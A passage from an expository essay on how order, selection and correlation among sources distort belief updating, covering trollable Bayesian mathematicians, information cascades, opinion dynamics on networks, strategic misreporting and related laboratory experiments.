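and neither probability on the right depends on the order of the evidence.

Grünwald and Halpern give the example of a computer that receives true statements about which of 100 people have a disease. Each statement rules out some of the $2^{100}$ possibilities. The remaining possibilities are those consistent with all the statements, regardless of the order in which the computer receives them.

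Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol may each be sick or healthy, and all eight combinations are equally likely. If a doctor first learns that at least two of them are sick, her probability that Ann is sick rises from 50% to 75%. If she then learns that Ann and Bob are not both sick, it returns to 50%. In the opposite order, it falls to 33% and then returns to 50%. So if the doctor has to decide after the first statement, whoever chooses which statement comes first can influence her decision.

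The order can also carry information if the source chose it for a reason. An ideal Bayesian would account for this by updating on the whole sequence of messages. But real reasoners have limited memories, and Grünwald and Halpern note that it may be infeasible to remember a long list of statements and check what is consistent with all of them.

### How to troll a mathematician

The ideal Bayesian also sees at once everything that follows from a statement. Mathematicians need proofs because they don't see all of this at once. A mathematician might reasonably give an unproved conjecture a probability of 80%, and revise that probability as she learns how the conjecture relates to other statements.

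Suppose a mathematician updates by Bayes' rule when someone proves a theorem to her. A computer could calculate her probabilities, which respect the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not" and are never zero for a theorem. Demski (2018), in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, describes his earlier result that every such mathematician is *trollable*. A troll who chooses which theorems to prove to her, and in what order, can push her belief in an unsettled statement as close to 0 or 1 as he likes, as often as he likes, without saying anything false.

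His main tool is the humble implication. If she learns that $A$ implies $B$, she rules out the case where $A$ is true and $B$ is false. The odds of $A$ become

$$\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(\text{not }A)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times P(B\mid A).$$

Learning that $A$ implies $B$ makes a person believe $A$ less, unless she was already sure that $B$ would be true if $A$ were. In an example from the discussion of Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), the probability that $A$ and $B$ are both true is 0.5, and the probability that only $A$ is true is 0.3. Learning that $A$ implies $B$ lowers the probability of $A$ from 0.8 to 0.71. Similarly, some students have more doubts about the axiom of choice after learning the Banach–Tarski theorem, which uses the axiom to prove that a solid ball can be divided into a few pieces that form two balls of the original size.

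If each consequence seems 50% likely given $A$, ten implications reduce the probability of $A$ from 80% to 0.4%. To raise it again, the troll proves statements of the form "$C$ implies $A$", where $C$ is false but the learner doesn't know this yet. Each proof rules out the case where $C$ is true and $A$ is false. If $C$ seemed 50% likely given that $A$ is false, this doubles the odds of $A$. Ten such proofs bring the probability back to 80%, and ten more raise it to 99.98%.

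The troll can always find a suitable statement to prove to her. Suppose that, given $A$, she thought every theorem more than 50% likely. Then she would think every refutable statement less than 50% likely, because its negation is a theorem. A program could therefore separate the provable statements from the refutable ones by checking whether she thought them more or less than 50% likely given $A$. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for ordinary arithmetic, so there is always some theorem $t$ that she thinks at most 50% likely given $A$. Since $t$ is a theorem, "$A$ implies $t$" is also a theorem, and the troll can prove it to her.

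This is a case of filtered evidence. The troll proves that $A$ implies $t$ but does not mention that $t$ is true whether or not $A$ is. If the learner had thought $t$ was unrelated to $A$, then learning $t$ would restore her original belief in $A$.

It might seem that she could protect herself by predicting what the troll will prove next. If she already expects a theorem, seeing it proved hardly changes her beliefs. But this doesn't work either, even against a troll who follows a simple and predictable plan. Suppose $A$ is a statement that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, and the troll goes through all the theorems $t_1,t_2,\dots$ of arithmetic in some fixed order, proving each time that $A$ implies the next one. After $n$ proofs, the odds of $A$ have changed by a factor of

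$$P(t_1\mid A)\times P(t_2\mid A,t_1)\times\cdots\times P(t_n\mid A,t_1,\dots,t_{n-1}),$$

which is the probability she originally gave, assuming $A$, to the first $n$ theorems all being true. If this stayed above some positive number forever, a program could use her probabilities to decide at random which statements are true, and would have a positive chance of producing a complete and consistent theory that included all of arithmetic. Logicians have proved that this is impossible too. The product must therefore shrink to zero, and her belief in $A$ shrinks with it.

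She could have far more computing power than the troll and still fail. Proving the theorems before he does would help, if her order doesn't depend on what she expects him to do. But then her own order might mislead her.

### Eisenstat's prior

Demski credits Sam Eisenstat with finding a solution. Eisenstat's construction first gives every sentence $S$ a positive weight $\mu(S)$, with the weights adding up to 1. We then imagine nature doing the following.

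1. Draw a sentence at random, with probability equal to its weight.
2. If elementary logic shows that it contradicts the sentences already accepted, discard it. Otherwise, add it to the list.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the probability that it appears somewhere on the list. Demski had already proposed a prior of this kind. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the order in which the mathematician will learn things. When the seventh theorem arrives, she updates on "the seventh sentence on the list is $S$", not just on "$S$ is true". So she updates on being shown the theorem, which is the same remedy as in the coin example.

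It is easy to derive limits on her beliefs. Suppose nothing on the list so far settles whether $S$ is true. The next accepted sentence is $S$ with probability $\mu(S)$ divided by the total weight of the sentences that are still allowed. That total is at most 1, so the probability is at least $\mu(S)$. In the same way, the next sentence is "not $S$" with probability at least $\mu(\text{not }S)$. Therefore

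$$\mu(S)\;\le\;P(S)\;\le\;1-\mu(\text{not }S),$$

whatever the troll has proved so far.

The troll's usual trick still has some effect. Suppose $A$, $B$ and their negations each have a weight of 0.01, and ignore all other sentences. The probability of $A$ starts at 50%. If the mathematician learns that $A$ implies $B$, she expects one of the four sentences to come next, each with a probability of 1/4. If it is $A$, then $A$ is true. If it is "not $A$" or "not $B$", then $A$ is false. If it is $B$, the probability of $A$ is still 50%. Her new probability for $A$ is $\tfrac14+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12=37.5\%$. The troll can repeat this with other consequences of $A$, but their negations must share a total weight of less than 1, so he can't keep lowering the probability by as much.

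Her beliefs also converge. This is clear for any statement that is eventually proved or refuted. The following argument covers a statement $S$ that is never proved or refuted.

1. Choose a finite set of sentences, including $S$, that has almost all of the total weight. If $S$ has a weight of 0.01 and everything outside the set has a combined weight of 0.0001, she is at least 99% sure that $S$ will be settled before any sentence from outside the set appears.
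2. A finite set has only finitely many combinations of true and false. After some point, the theorems she learns have ruled out every combination that they will ever rule out.
3. From then on, new theorems can affect her belief in $S$ only through sentences outside the set, and she thinks it very unlikely that these will matter. Her belief can hardly move any more. A larger set makes the remaining movement as small as one likes.

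The limit of her beliefs depends only on which theorems she eventually learns, not on their order. If she eventually learns every theorem of some theory, the limit is a probability distribution over complete and consistent versions of that theory. A computer can calculate her probabilities at each stage to any desired accuracy, although this might take an extremely long time.

This is consistent with the theorem about trolls, which assumes that a mathematician updates only on each theorem she is shown, or on the fact that it is provable. Eisenstat's mathematician also has a model of how theorems reach her.

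### How much protection this gives

The limits on her beliefs are very weak for nearly all statements. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected that the weights add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level. Guaranteeing that a belief stays between 1% and 99% requires a weight of at least 1% for both the statement and its negation, which is possible for at most 50 statements. For the others, the limits allow a troll to swing her belief across almost the whole range. The reader also found it unnatural to protect a few statements and not others that are essentially the same, such as the endless similar cases covered by a single proof by induction.

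One reply is that convergence holds for every statement, so the swings must eventually die out. But nobody can tell in general when they will, because that depends on theorems that have not appeared yet.

Another weakness is that her model of nature is wrong and she never corrects it. If a troll shows her a thousand theorems of the same kind, she still expects the next one to come from the original distribution. Keeping the model fixed protects her, but it also prevents her from learning patterns. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) looks for a version of Eisenstat's prior that draws programs that print whole lists of sentences, instead of drawing one sentence at a time. Priors of that kind can give positive probability to some infinite patterns.

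This problem can also arise without a troll. *bayes a kinda sorta masterpost* (nostalgebraist, 2017) criticises the idea that Bayesian probability is a complete account of rational belief. In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist calculated what happens when someone starts by treating several statements as independent and each 70% likely, then notices that each implies the next.

| Statements in the chain | Probability of the last one |
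|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 99.988% |

Such chains are easy to find. For example, if California is a US state in 2100, then the United States exists in 2100. Anyone who happens to think of enough statements that imply the same conclusion will become almost certain of it, without having learned anything about the world. Demski shares this worry, and is less concerned about hostile trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves by the order in which they look for proofs.

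Another participant in the discussion replied that a Bayesian should always assign some probability to someone having selected the evidence. If the evidence keeps pointing the same way, she will come to suspect selection and discount the evidence. This works for coins, where she can list the likely rules. For logical statements, the participant admitted that the model was too complicated to work out in a quick calculation. Nostalgebraist answered that misleading runs will sometimes occur by bad luck even when nobody selects the evidence, unless something about the order prevents them.

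Nostalgebraist accepts that Eisenstat's prior makes the order of evidence irrelevant, but doubts that it captures how mathematicians think. Many of them believe that P is not equal to NP, partly because so many ways the two could have been equal have failed. This reasoning is hard to make sense of if theorems are random draws from a fixed distribution. Nostalgebraist also knew of no way to apply the prior to real decisions.

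In 2018, Demski still considered *logical induction* the best available theory of uncertainty about logic. It treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary betting market, and sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The resulting beliefs are untrollable, but they don't exactly follow Bayes' rule. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so a logical inductor can be badly wrong when it has to make a decision.

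## Learning from sources that learn from one another

When sources report one after another, the later ones have often heard the earlier reports. Even an honest report then includes what the source learned from the others. Someone who treats the reports as independent counts the same evidence several times.

### Information cascades

Suppose surgeons decide in turn whether to adopt a new operation, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each has private evidence that points to the better operation 70% of the time. She also sees what every earlier surgeon chose, but not why. If all the evidence she knows of, including her own, is evenly balanced, she follows her own.

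1. The first surgeon follows her own evidence, so her choice reveals it.
2. The second also follows her own evidence, because the worst it can do is balance the first surgeon's. Her choice reveals it too.
3. If both adopted, the third adopts as well. Even if her own evidence is unfavourable, it is outnumbered two to one.
4. The third surgeon's choice therefore reveals nothing about her evidence. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after her.
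5. If the first two disagreed, their evidence cancels out and the third surgeon starts afresh.

This is an *information cascade*. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how it can arise among perfectly rational people, as Abhijit Banerjee did independently the same year. Here, imitation starts once one side leads by two. From a tie, the next two surgeons are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09; otherwise they cancel out and the tie remains. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 16%.

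A cascade has a lower error rate than the 30% of a surgeon who decides alone, but it wastes nearly all the evidence. If 100 surgeons pooled their evidence, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases. In a cascade, someone who understands the process should be 84% sure after two adoptions and no surer after a million.

Because a cascade is based on so little evidence, a public report can break it even if the report is no more informative than one surgeon's private evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculate the effect of such reports when private evidence is right 75% of the time. Without public reports, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public report per 1,000 people, and to 98% with an average of ten.

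A public report can do harm if it comes too early. Suppose that, before any of them has chosen, the surgeons hear a report that is right 71% of the time. It outweighs each surgeon's own evidence, so everyone follows it and the error rate is 29% instead of 16%. A first surgeon who is slightly better informed than the rest has the same effect. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which limited the senior judges' influence.

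The 16% error rate also depends on how surgeons break ties. It rises to 25% if they toss a coin, because doing so hides their evidence from everyone after them. A slightly overconfident surgeon can therefore help the group, because she follows her own evidence when she ought to be indifferent.

### What restores learning

The simplest remedy is for people to share their evidence as well as their choices. The evidence then keeps accumulating, and eventually everyone chooses correctly.

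Finer choices can also help, because they reveal more about what someone believes. Suppose each surgeon chooses what share of her patients should get the new operation, and her loss is the squared distance between that share and the right one, which is 0 or 1.

| Shares allowed | When imitation starts | Long-run squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | One side leads by two | 0.155 |
| 0, ½, 1 | Immediately, at ½ | 0.250 |
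| 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | One side leads by four | 0.033 |
| Any share | Never | 0 |

Adding a middle option makes things worse because the first surgeon prefers it whatever her evidence, so nobody learns anything from her choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that even 49 options are no better than three when private evidence is right only 51% of the time. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any number but gain only if they choose exactly the right one, so they copy earlier choices exactly, and wrong cascades still occur.

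Learning also succeeds if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that this condition is necessary and sufficient for people who see only each other's choices to be sure of eventually learning the truth. A surgeon with overwhelming evidence will go against a mistaken consensus, and the others will understand why. But such surgeons may be so rare that learning is extremely slow. If gathering evidence takes even a little money or effort, people eventually stop gathering it, and learning stops.

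### Learners who count the same evidence twice

Rational surgeons know that a long line of imitators is no more informative than its first two members. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, study people who overlook this and take each choice as a sign of the chooser's own evidence. Such people treat 100 adoptions as 100 pieces of evidence instead of two. This mistake is called *redundancy neglect*.

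Counting the same evidence repeatedly does damage even when everyone reports an exact probability. A rational surgeon would combine her own evidence with only the latest report, because that report already includes all the earlier evidence. A naive surgeon combines all the reports as if they were independent. If every surgeon is naive, the third counts the first one's evidence twice, once from the first report and once from the second. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times.

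In the table below, the operation really is better, but the first two surgeons have misleading evidence.

| Surgeon | Her own evidence | Correct probability that it is better | Naive probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Against | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | Against | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | For | 30% | 16% |
| 4 | For | 50% | 3% |
| 5 | For | 70% | 0.1% |
| 6 | For | 84% | 0.0001% |

If only the first surgeon's evidence is misleading, all the naive surgeons after her stay at 50%, no matter how many of them have evidence in favour.

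Rational people can't often be confidently wrong, because if they are 99% sure, they are right 99% of the time. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, naive learners became certain of the wrong answer 11% of the time, in a setting where rational learners always find the truth. Seeing other people's choices can even leave naive learners worse off. Three of them who take turns forever, getting new evidence each time, may settle on a falsehood together even though each could learn the truth alone. Eyster and Rabin deliberately model an extreme form of the mistake, and how often people make it is a question for experiments.

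Avoiding double-counting can require going against what others say. Suppose Ann reports 70%. Bob and Carol have each heard Ann but not each other, and both report about 84%. Multiplying the odds of Bob's and Carol's reports counts Ann's evidence twice, so a listener has to divide by Ann's odds once, which gives about 93%. An aggregator divides by the prior for the same reason when combining independent forecasts. If Ann's report had been more confident and Bob's and Carol's the same, the correct answer would be lower. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) cite a 2014 result by Eyster and Rabin that rational learners should imitate only to a limited extent in nearly all settings, and should often do the opposite of what some earlier people did.

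### Small mistakes about other people

Redundancy neglect is a large mistake, but small mistakes can also do a lot of harm, as Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) show in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*. In their model, everyone starts with some private evidence about, for example, the quality of a product. After that, people learn only by meeting others at random and seeing their actions, which depend on both tastes and beliefs. Everyone learns the truth if people know how tastes vary in the population, but if they are even slightly wrong about this, they may all become certain of the same answer, whatever the truth is.

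In a simplified example, quality runs from 0 to 100, and if everyone believes it is 60, then 60% of people buy. But everyone slightly overestimates how keen other people are, and would expect 61% to buy at that quality. When they see only 60% buying, they conclude that the quality must be 59. Then only 59% buy, so they conclude that it is 58, and this continues until their estimate reaches zero. Nothing stops the decline, because purchases now depend on what people believe about the product and no longer on the product itself.

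This could not happen to someone who kept testing the product with a slightly inaccurate instrument. Her belief would end up only slightly wrong, because each new reading would still depend on the real quality. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) contrasts the fragility result with work by Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser, who found that learning is robust to small errors in a broad class of models. Frick and colleagues explain that those models include an assumption that prevents beliefs from ceasing to depend on the truth.

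Learning is also more robust when there are fewer possible answers. If the quality in the example could only be 0, 50 or 100, people who expected 51% to buy and saw 50% would still conclude that the quality was 50. Frick and colleagues prove that for any finite number of possible answers, learning succeeds if the error is small enough, but the tolerable error shrinks to zero as the number of answers grows. They suggest that a consumer protection agency might therefore do better to release only vague information.

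*Learning about informativeness* describes a 2023 result by Itai Arieli and others that slightly underestimating the quality of everyone else's information can reduce the number of wrong choices, because people then rely more on their own evidence.

### Repeated averaging on a network

In large networks, working out who has heard what is too hard for most people. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simpler model in 1974, in which everyone repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' opinions. If the network is well enough connected, all opinions converge to

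$$\sum_i \pi_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s initial opinion and $\pi_i$ her influence. The influences add up to 1. A person's influence is high if influential people give her opinion a lot of weight.

Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 when such a consensus is accurate. If the initial opinions have independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the consensus has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i\pi_i^2$, where $\pi_i$ is person $i$'s influence. As the population grows, this variance approaches zero if and only if the largest individual influence does. Suppose everyone in a town gives a newspaper columnist a weight of 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over the whole town. The columnist's influence is then at least 10%, so at least a tenth of his error remains in the consensus, however large the town is.

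If the columnist stops listening to anyone, the whole town eventually adopts his opinion. In each round, the gap between his opinion and the average opinion of the others shrinks by about 10%, so only 0.5% of it remains after 50 rounds. A weight of 1% would lead to the same result but take about ten times as long. The townspeople use their own evidence only once, at the start, while the columnist repeats his opinion in every round.

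People can partly protect themselves by returning to their own evidence. If each person permanently gives her own initial opinion a weight of 10%, and reduces the weight she gives the rest of the town by the same amount, the average opinion ends up halfway between the columnist's view and the average of the town's initial opinions.

### Dropping the most extreme neighbours

A stronger defence is for each person in the network to use a version of the truncated mean. In each round, she discards the $k$ highest of her neighbours' opinions above her own and the $k$ lowest of those below it (or all of them, if there are fewer than $k$ on that side), then averages the rest with her own. As long as at most $k$ of her neighbours are corrupted, her new opinion stays within the range of the honest opinions, for the same reason as with the truncated mean.

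But the honest people may never agree. Suppose two offices have 50 people each, and each person listens to all her colleagues and to one person in the other office. Everyone in one office starts with an opinion of 20, and everyone in the other starts with 30. With $k=1$, each person discards the only opinion that differs from her own, so the two offices stay at 20 and 30 even though everyone listens to 50 people.

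The network must therefore have enough links between groups, whichever groups we choose. Heath LeBlanc and colleagues proved in 2013 that honest people converge to a common opinion if the network is *$(2k+1)$-robust*. This means that for any two groups with no members in common, at least one has a member who listens to at least $2k+1$ people outside that group. To see why this helps, suppose one group is the honest people with the highest opinions, the other is those with the lowest, and the well-connected member is in the high group. At most $k$ of her outside neighbours are corrupted, so at least $k+1$ are honest people with lower opinions. She discards at most $k$ of these, and the rest pull her opinion down.

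The common opinion lies within the range of the honest initial opinions, but it may be far from their average. Like the median, the method can also ignore a lone honest person with unusual evidence.

### Judging one source by another

Someone who knows how one source leans can judge other sources by comparing them with it. In an example from *Learning News Bias* (2023), a reader notices that an unfamiliar social media account is consistently more conservative than Fox News and concludes that the account is far to the right. This method works if the reader is right about how Fox News leans.

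*Misspecified Model Estimation and Its Impact on Predictions* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies learning when the source used to judge other sources is itself biased. Suppose a senior rater scores minority workers 10 points too low, but their manager believes the rater is neutral. Real differences in productivity account for 80% of the variance in the rater's scores, and the rest is random error. The manager therefore attributes 8 of the missing 10 points to low productivity and 2 to rating errors. When a new rater gives fair scores, the manager concludes that this rater is 8 points too generous and corrects for it.

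Hiring additional fair raters does not help if their errors are independent of the senior rater's. The manager judges each of them to be 8 points too generous, so her estimates of the workers stay 8 points too low. Training the senior rater to score more consistently increases the distortion, because the manager then trusts his scores more. If the variance of his random errors halves, the distortion rises from 8 to 8.9 points. The only real remedy in this example is to correct the manager's belief about the senior rater.

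*Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners* (Kornemann, 2026) uses an investment example to show that even a source the learner understands perfectly can harm her if she misunderstands the others. Suppose two assets each return 10%. An investor reads one report on the first asset's return and another on the average of the two, and both correctly give 10%. But she wrongly believes that both reports overstate the first asset's return by a quarter, so she infers returns of 8% and 10%. A bank then tells her, correctly, that the two returns add up to 20%.

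| | First asset | Second asset | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Her estimate before the bank's report | 8.0% | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| Her estimate afterwards | 7.9% | 11.7% | 19.6% |

No pair of returns fits all three reports as she understands them, so she chooses the pair that fits best, here by least squares. Her estimate of the sum improves, but her estimates of both assets get worse. Kornemann proves that this cannot happen with only one unknown quantity. When there are several, an adviser can be sure of doing no harm only if he knows enough about how the learner interprets her other sources. Knowing what those sources really measure is not enough.

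### Strategic reports on several networks

In the models so far, everyone except corrupted neighbours reports honestly. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) extends DeGroot's model to let people misreport their opinions strategically. For example, a city council may combine comments on a building plan from a website, a public meeting and a mailing list, and residents can say something different on each channel. They want the final consensus to be close to their own opinion, but incur a penalty that grows with the square of any exaggeration.

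Suppose a resident's opinion is $\theta$, the consensus is $y$, her report on one channel has a weight of $\omega$ in that consensus, and $c$ measures how costly it is for her to lie there. Her best report on that channel is

$$\theta+\frac{\omega}{c}\,(\theta-y).$$

Everyone whose report has influence therefore exaggerates away from the consensus, and people exaggerate most when their reports have a lot of influence and they lose little by lying. As a result, the council will overestimate how divided the residents are. Exaggerations in opposite directions can cancel out, so the consensus shifts only if the people who can manipulate it most easily also tend to be on the same side of it.

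Extra channels often make manipulation harder. If the council divides its attention equally between two similar channels, each report counts half as much as it would alone. The resident then exaggerates half as much on each channel, so her total effect across both is also halved. This assumes that lying on each channel is a separate burden for her, which may not be true of someone who pastes the same comment everywhere.

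In an example with six people whose opinions range from −1 to 1.5, manipulation shifts the consensus by 0.174 when there is one channel. A second channel, where lying is even easier for the most extreme person, reduces the shift to 0.143 if it gets 22% of the attention. If it gets more than about 44%, the shift is larger than with one channel, and if it gets all the attention, the shift is 0.441.

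A new channel can also do harm by making extreme people more central. In another example, an extremist is the hub of the new channel, and giving that channel 11% of the attention increases the shift from 0.017 to 0.022. Forcing people to say the same thing on every channel makes each of them less able to manipulate the result, but it does not always reduce the overall shift, because it can also weaken manipulation that was cancelling out someone else's.

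Ebrahimi and Franceschetti measure all these shifts from the consensus the same network would reach if everyone were honest. If one columnist has too much influence in the network, his error remains in the result even when the shift is zero.

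## Experiments with people

Most theorems about correlated sources describe decision-makers who do not know how the sources' reports overlap. In the experiments in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), people knew exactly how the reports overlapped, but many still counted the same evidence several times.

### Overlapping messages

The subjects, mostly students in Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more the closer they came. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate of equal quality. One group of subjects saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages, of A with B, A with C and A with D. In one of the ten tasks the numbers were these:

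| | First message | Second | Third | Fourth | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7.75 |
| Overlapping messages | 12 | 10.5 | 11 | 6 | 9.88 |

Both groups had the same information, because anyone who sees 12 and 10.5 can double the 10.5, subtract 12 and recover B's estimate of 9. Someone who averages the overlapping messages gives A five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter, which makes the four estimates only as informative as about 2.3 equally weighted ones. The median would not have helped, since it is 10.75 for the overlapping messages.

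The baseline had 47 subjects in each group, and another 94 did the same tasks for three times the pay. In nine of the ten tasks, the two groups gave significantly different answers, in the direction expected if subjects double-count. At the normal rate of pay, double-counting cost subjects about €2.70, almost half of what they typically earned on top of the fixed fee.

Enke and Zimmermann measure the mistake on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the plain average of the overlapping messages. The median subject in the baseline scored 0.68, but most people were near 0 or 1. Eyster and Rabin's naive learner, which they meant as an extreme case, therefore describes many of these subjects fairly well, as the rational learner does many others. Subjects with better school grades and intelligence test scores made the mistake less. Tripling the pay made people work longer on the problem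 but hardly changed their answers.

Changing the task had much more effect, as the medians that Enke and Zimmermann list for each version show.

| Version with overlapping messages | Subjects | Median neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47 | 0.68 |
| Triple pay | 47 | 0.65 |
| Two computers, two messages | 47 | 0.00 |
| Two computers, more messages | 47 | 0.25 |

The two-message version was almost too easy, because one of the messages was the correct answer. The last two rows make a more informative comparison, because both versions require the same arithmetic, yet the extra messages raised average neglect by 0.34. In another version, subjects did some tasks with independent estimates and some with overlapping ones, and were instructed to watch which was which. This lowered average neglect from 0.54 to about 0.29. A hint to think carefully about what the averages meant worked about as well.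 So most subjects could do the arithmetic but had trouble noticing that there was anything to correct.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When 46 subjects could start the baseline task as soon as they had read the instructions, their median score was only 0.24. Another variant gave a median of 0.39.

Experience also seems unlikely to correct the mistake. In four of the ten tasks, including the one above, where the true number was 10, the naive answer happened to be closer to the truth than the correct one. Enke and Zimmermann also ran markets in which traders saw the true value and their profits and losses after every round. Overlapping news still distorted prices, and the traders learned little if anything. Subjects who read real newspaper reports of overlapping growth forecasts made the same kind of mistake.

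### Following earlier choices

People who learn from other people's choices have a harder task, because nobody tells them which choices copy earlier ones. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had subjects guess in turn which of two urns the experimenter was using. Each subject privately saw one draw from the urn, heard all the earlier guesses and earned money for a correct guess.

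In Anderson and Holt's experiment, subjects took turns drawing a ball and guessing which of two urns it came from. Two thirds of the balls in one urn were light, and two thirds of those in the other were dark. Like the third surgeon in a cascade, a subject who draws a dark ball after two guesses of the light urn should also guess the light urn, and will be right two times in three. Rational cascades formed in most of the periods in which the early guesses made them possible, which is close to what the theory of Bikhchandani and colleagues predicts.

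A subject who sticks with her dark ball either gives it more than twice the weight of each earlier guess or doubts that the earlier subjects knew what they were doing. The doubt would have to be serious, because she should follow them even if she thought that each had ignored their own ball and guessed at random 40% of the time. If she doesn't follow them, she lowers her chance of being right from two thirds to one third, but like the overconfident surgeon, she helps the people after her. If everyone followed their own ball until one side led by three guesses instead of two, the share of cascades on the wrong urn would fall from 20% to 11% in a long sequence.

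Guesses alone can't show how much weight people put on their own evidence, because a subject whose ball agrees with the crowd makes the same guess whether or not they use it. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore elicited subjects' beliefs, gave them evidence of varying strength instead of a coloured ball, and analysed their behaviour with a model that allows for mistakes by earlier subjects. This method can distinguish a cascade, where people disregard their own evidence, from a herd, where they all happen to choose alike.

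How people are paid also matters. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded subjects for agreeing with the others. They observed substantial cascades. This is a concern for systems such as blockchain oracles that pay whoever sides with the majority, at least if participants can see earlier answers.

### Advice from interested parties

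In experiments with a single biased adviser, advisers are usually more honest than Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium allows, and receivers believe too much of what they hear. In Battaglini's theory, a receiver with two advisers and two questions can learn everything. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested whether people learn everything in this setting.

In their experiment, two experts knew the right answer to both questions, and each recommended a pair of answers to a decision-maker. There were 129,600 possible pairs, all equally likely to be right. In the simplest treatment, one expert was biased only on the first question and the other only on the second, so the decision-maker could follow each expert on the question where he had no bias. Just under a quarter of decisions were exactly right, and many more were close.

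Vespa and Wilson then rotated the biases so that each expert was biased on both questions. In theory this changes nothing essential, but the decision-maker now has to use the experts' disagreement on one question to correct the answer to the other. Suppose the right budgets are 40 million euros for flood defences and 60 million for roads. The first expert wants more spent on both, and exaggerates equally on each. The second wants more spent on flood defences and less on roads, and also exaggerates equally on each.

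| | Flood defences | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| First adviser's report | 55 | 75 |
| Second adviser's report | 60 | 40 |
| Average of the reports | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Right amount | 40 | 60 |

Both flood figures are too high, and the road figures are needed to work out by how much. The advisers exaggerate roads in opposite directions, so the gap of 35 between their road figures is the sum of their two exaggerations. Half of that, 17.5, is the average exaggeration on flood defences, and subtracting it from the average flood figure of 57.5 gives 40. In the same way, half the gap of 5 between the flood figures, 2.5, is the correction to the average road figure.

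The experts exaggerated roughly as this calculation requires, so their advice contained the information decision-makers needed. But the decision-makers ignored what the advice on one question revealed about the other. When the experts had opposite biases on a question, decision-makers averaged their figures, giving more weight to the less biased expert. When both were biased the same way, a common response was to take the less exaggerated figure and subtract a fixed amount. These were fairly sophisticated ways to treat each question separately, and they happen to produce the right answer in the simplest treatment, which explains its success. Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever controls the terms of a debate should try to divide it into questions on which at least one expert has no stake.

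### Rivals who pay to misreport

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, studied advisers for whom lying is costly. They ran 30 rounds with 192 students in groups of three. In each round the computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and showed it to two senders. A receiver guessed whether it was positive. The first sender earned 800 points more if she guessed positive, and the second 800 more if she guessed negative. The senders could report any number in the range, but each unit of exaggeration cost them 8⅓ points. In half the groups, only the first sender could report.

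A sender who misreports the number by more than 96 units loses more than he can gain. The receiver can therefore always be right if she guesses "positive" only when the first sender reports 96 or more, and the first sender reports at least 96 whenever the number is positive. Her rule is like that of a regulator who insists on a high reported safety margin. In other equilibria, the receiver learns much less.

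| | One sender | Two rival senders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, best equilibrium | 100% | 100% |
| Correct guesses, experiment | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Correct guesses, less informative equilibrium | 53% | 62% |
| Points spent on misreporting, per group and round | 86 | 182 |

The second sender doubled the spending on lies without making a significant difference to the receivers' earnings. Both senders ended up worse off.

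The senders were partly responsible for the failure, because they hardly ever sent the extreme reports that the best equilibrium requires. About half of their reports were true, and the average exaggeration was about 10 units. But receivers also wasted information. A lone sender claimed the number was positive 95% of the time when it was and 39% of the time when it was negative, so a receiver who always believed the claim would have been right about 78% of the time. The actual receivers were too suspicious and did worse. With two senders, a receiver who always believed the same one would have been right about 74% or 77% of the time, depending on which. Receivers who consulted both therefore did no better than if they had always believed one of them.

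When the two reports had the same sign, receivers were right 95% of the time. When the signs differed, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The groups changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation, which probably made the task harder than it is in most real markets for advice.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Albertazzi and colleagues cite two with a single question, in which senders could say anything and a second expert did not improve decisions. They also cite a 2021 study by Sheth in which senders could hide information but not lie. Competition clearly increased disclosure in that study and helped receivers, though some information stayed hidden. A second sender therefore seems more useful when the receiver can trust what the senders show her.

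### Do manipulators pay for better prices?

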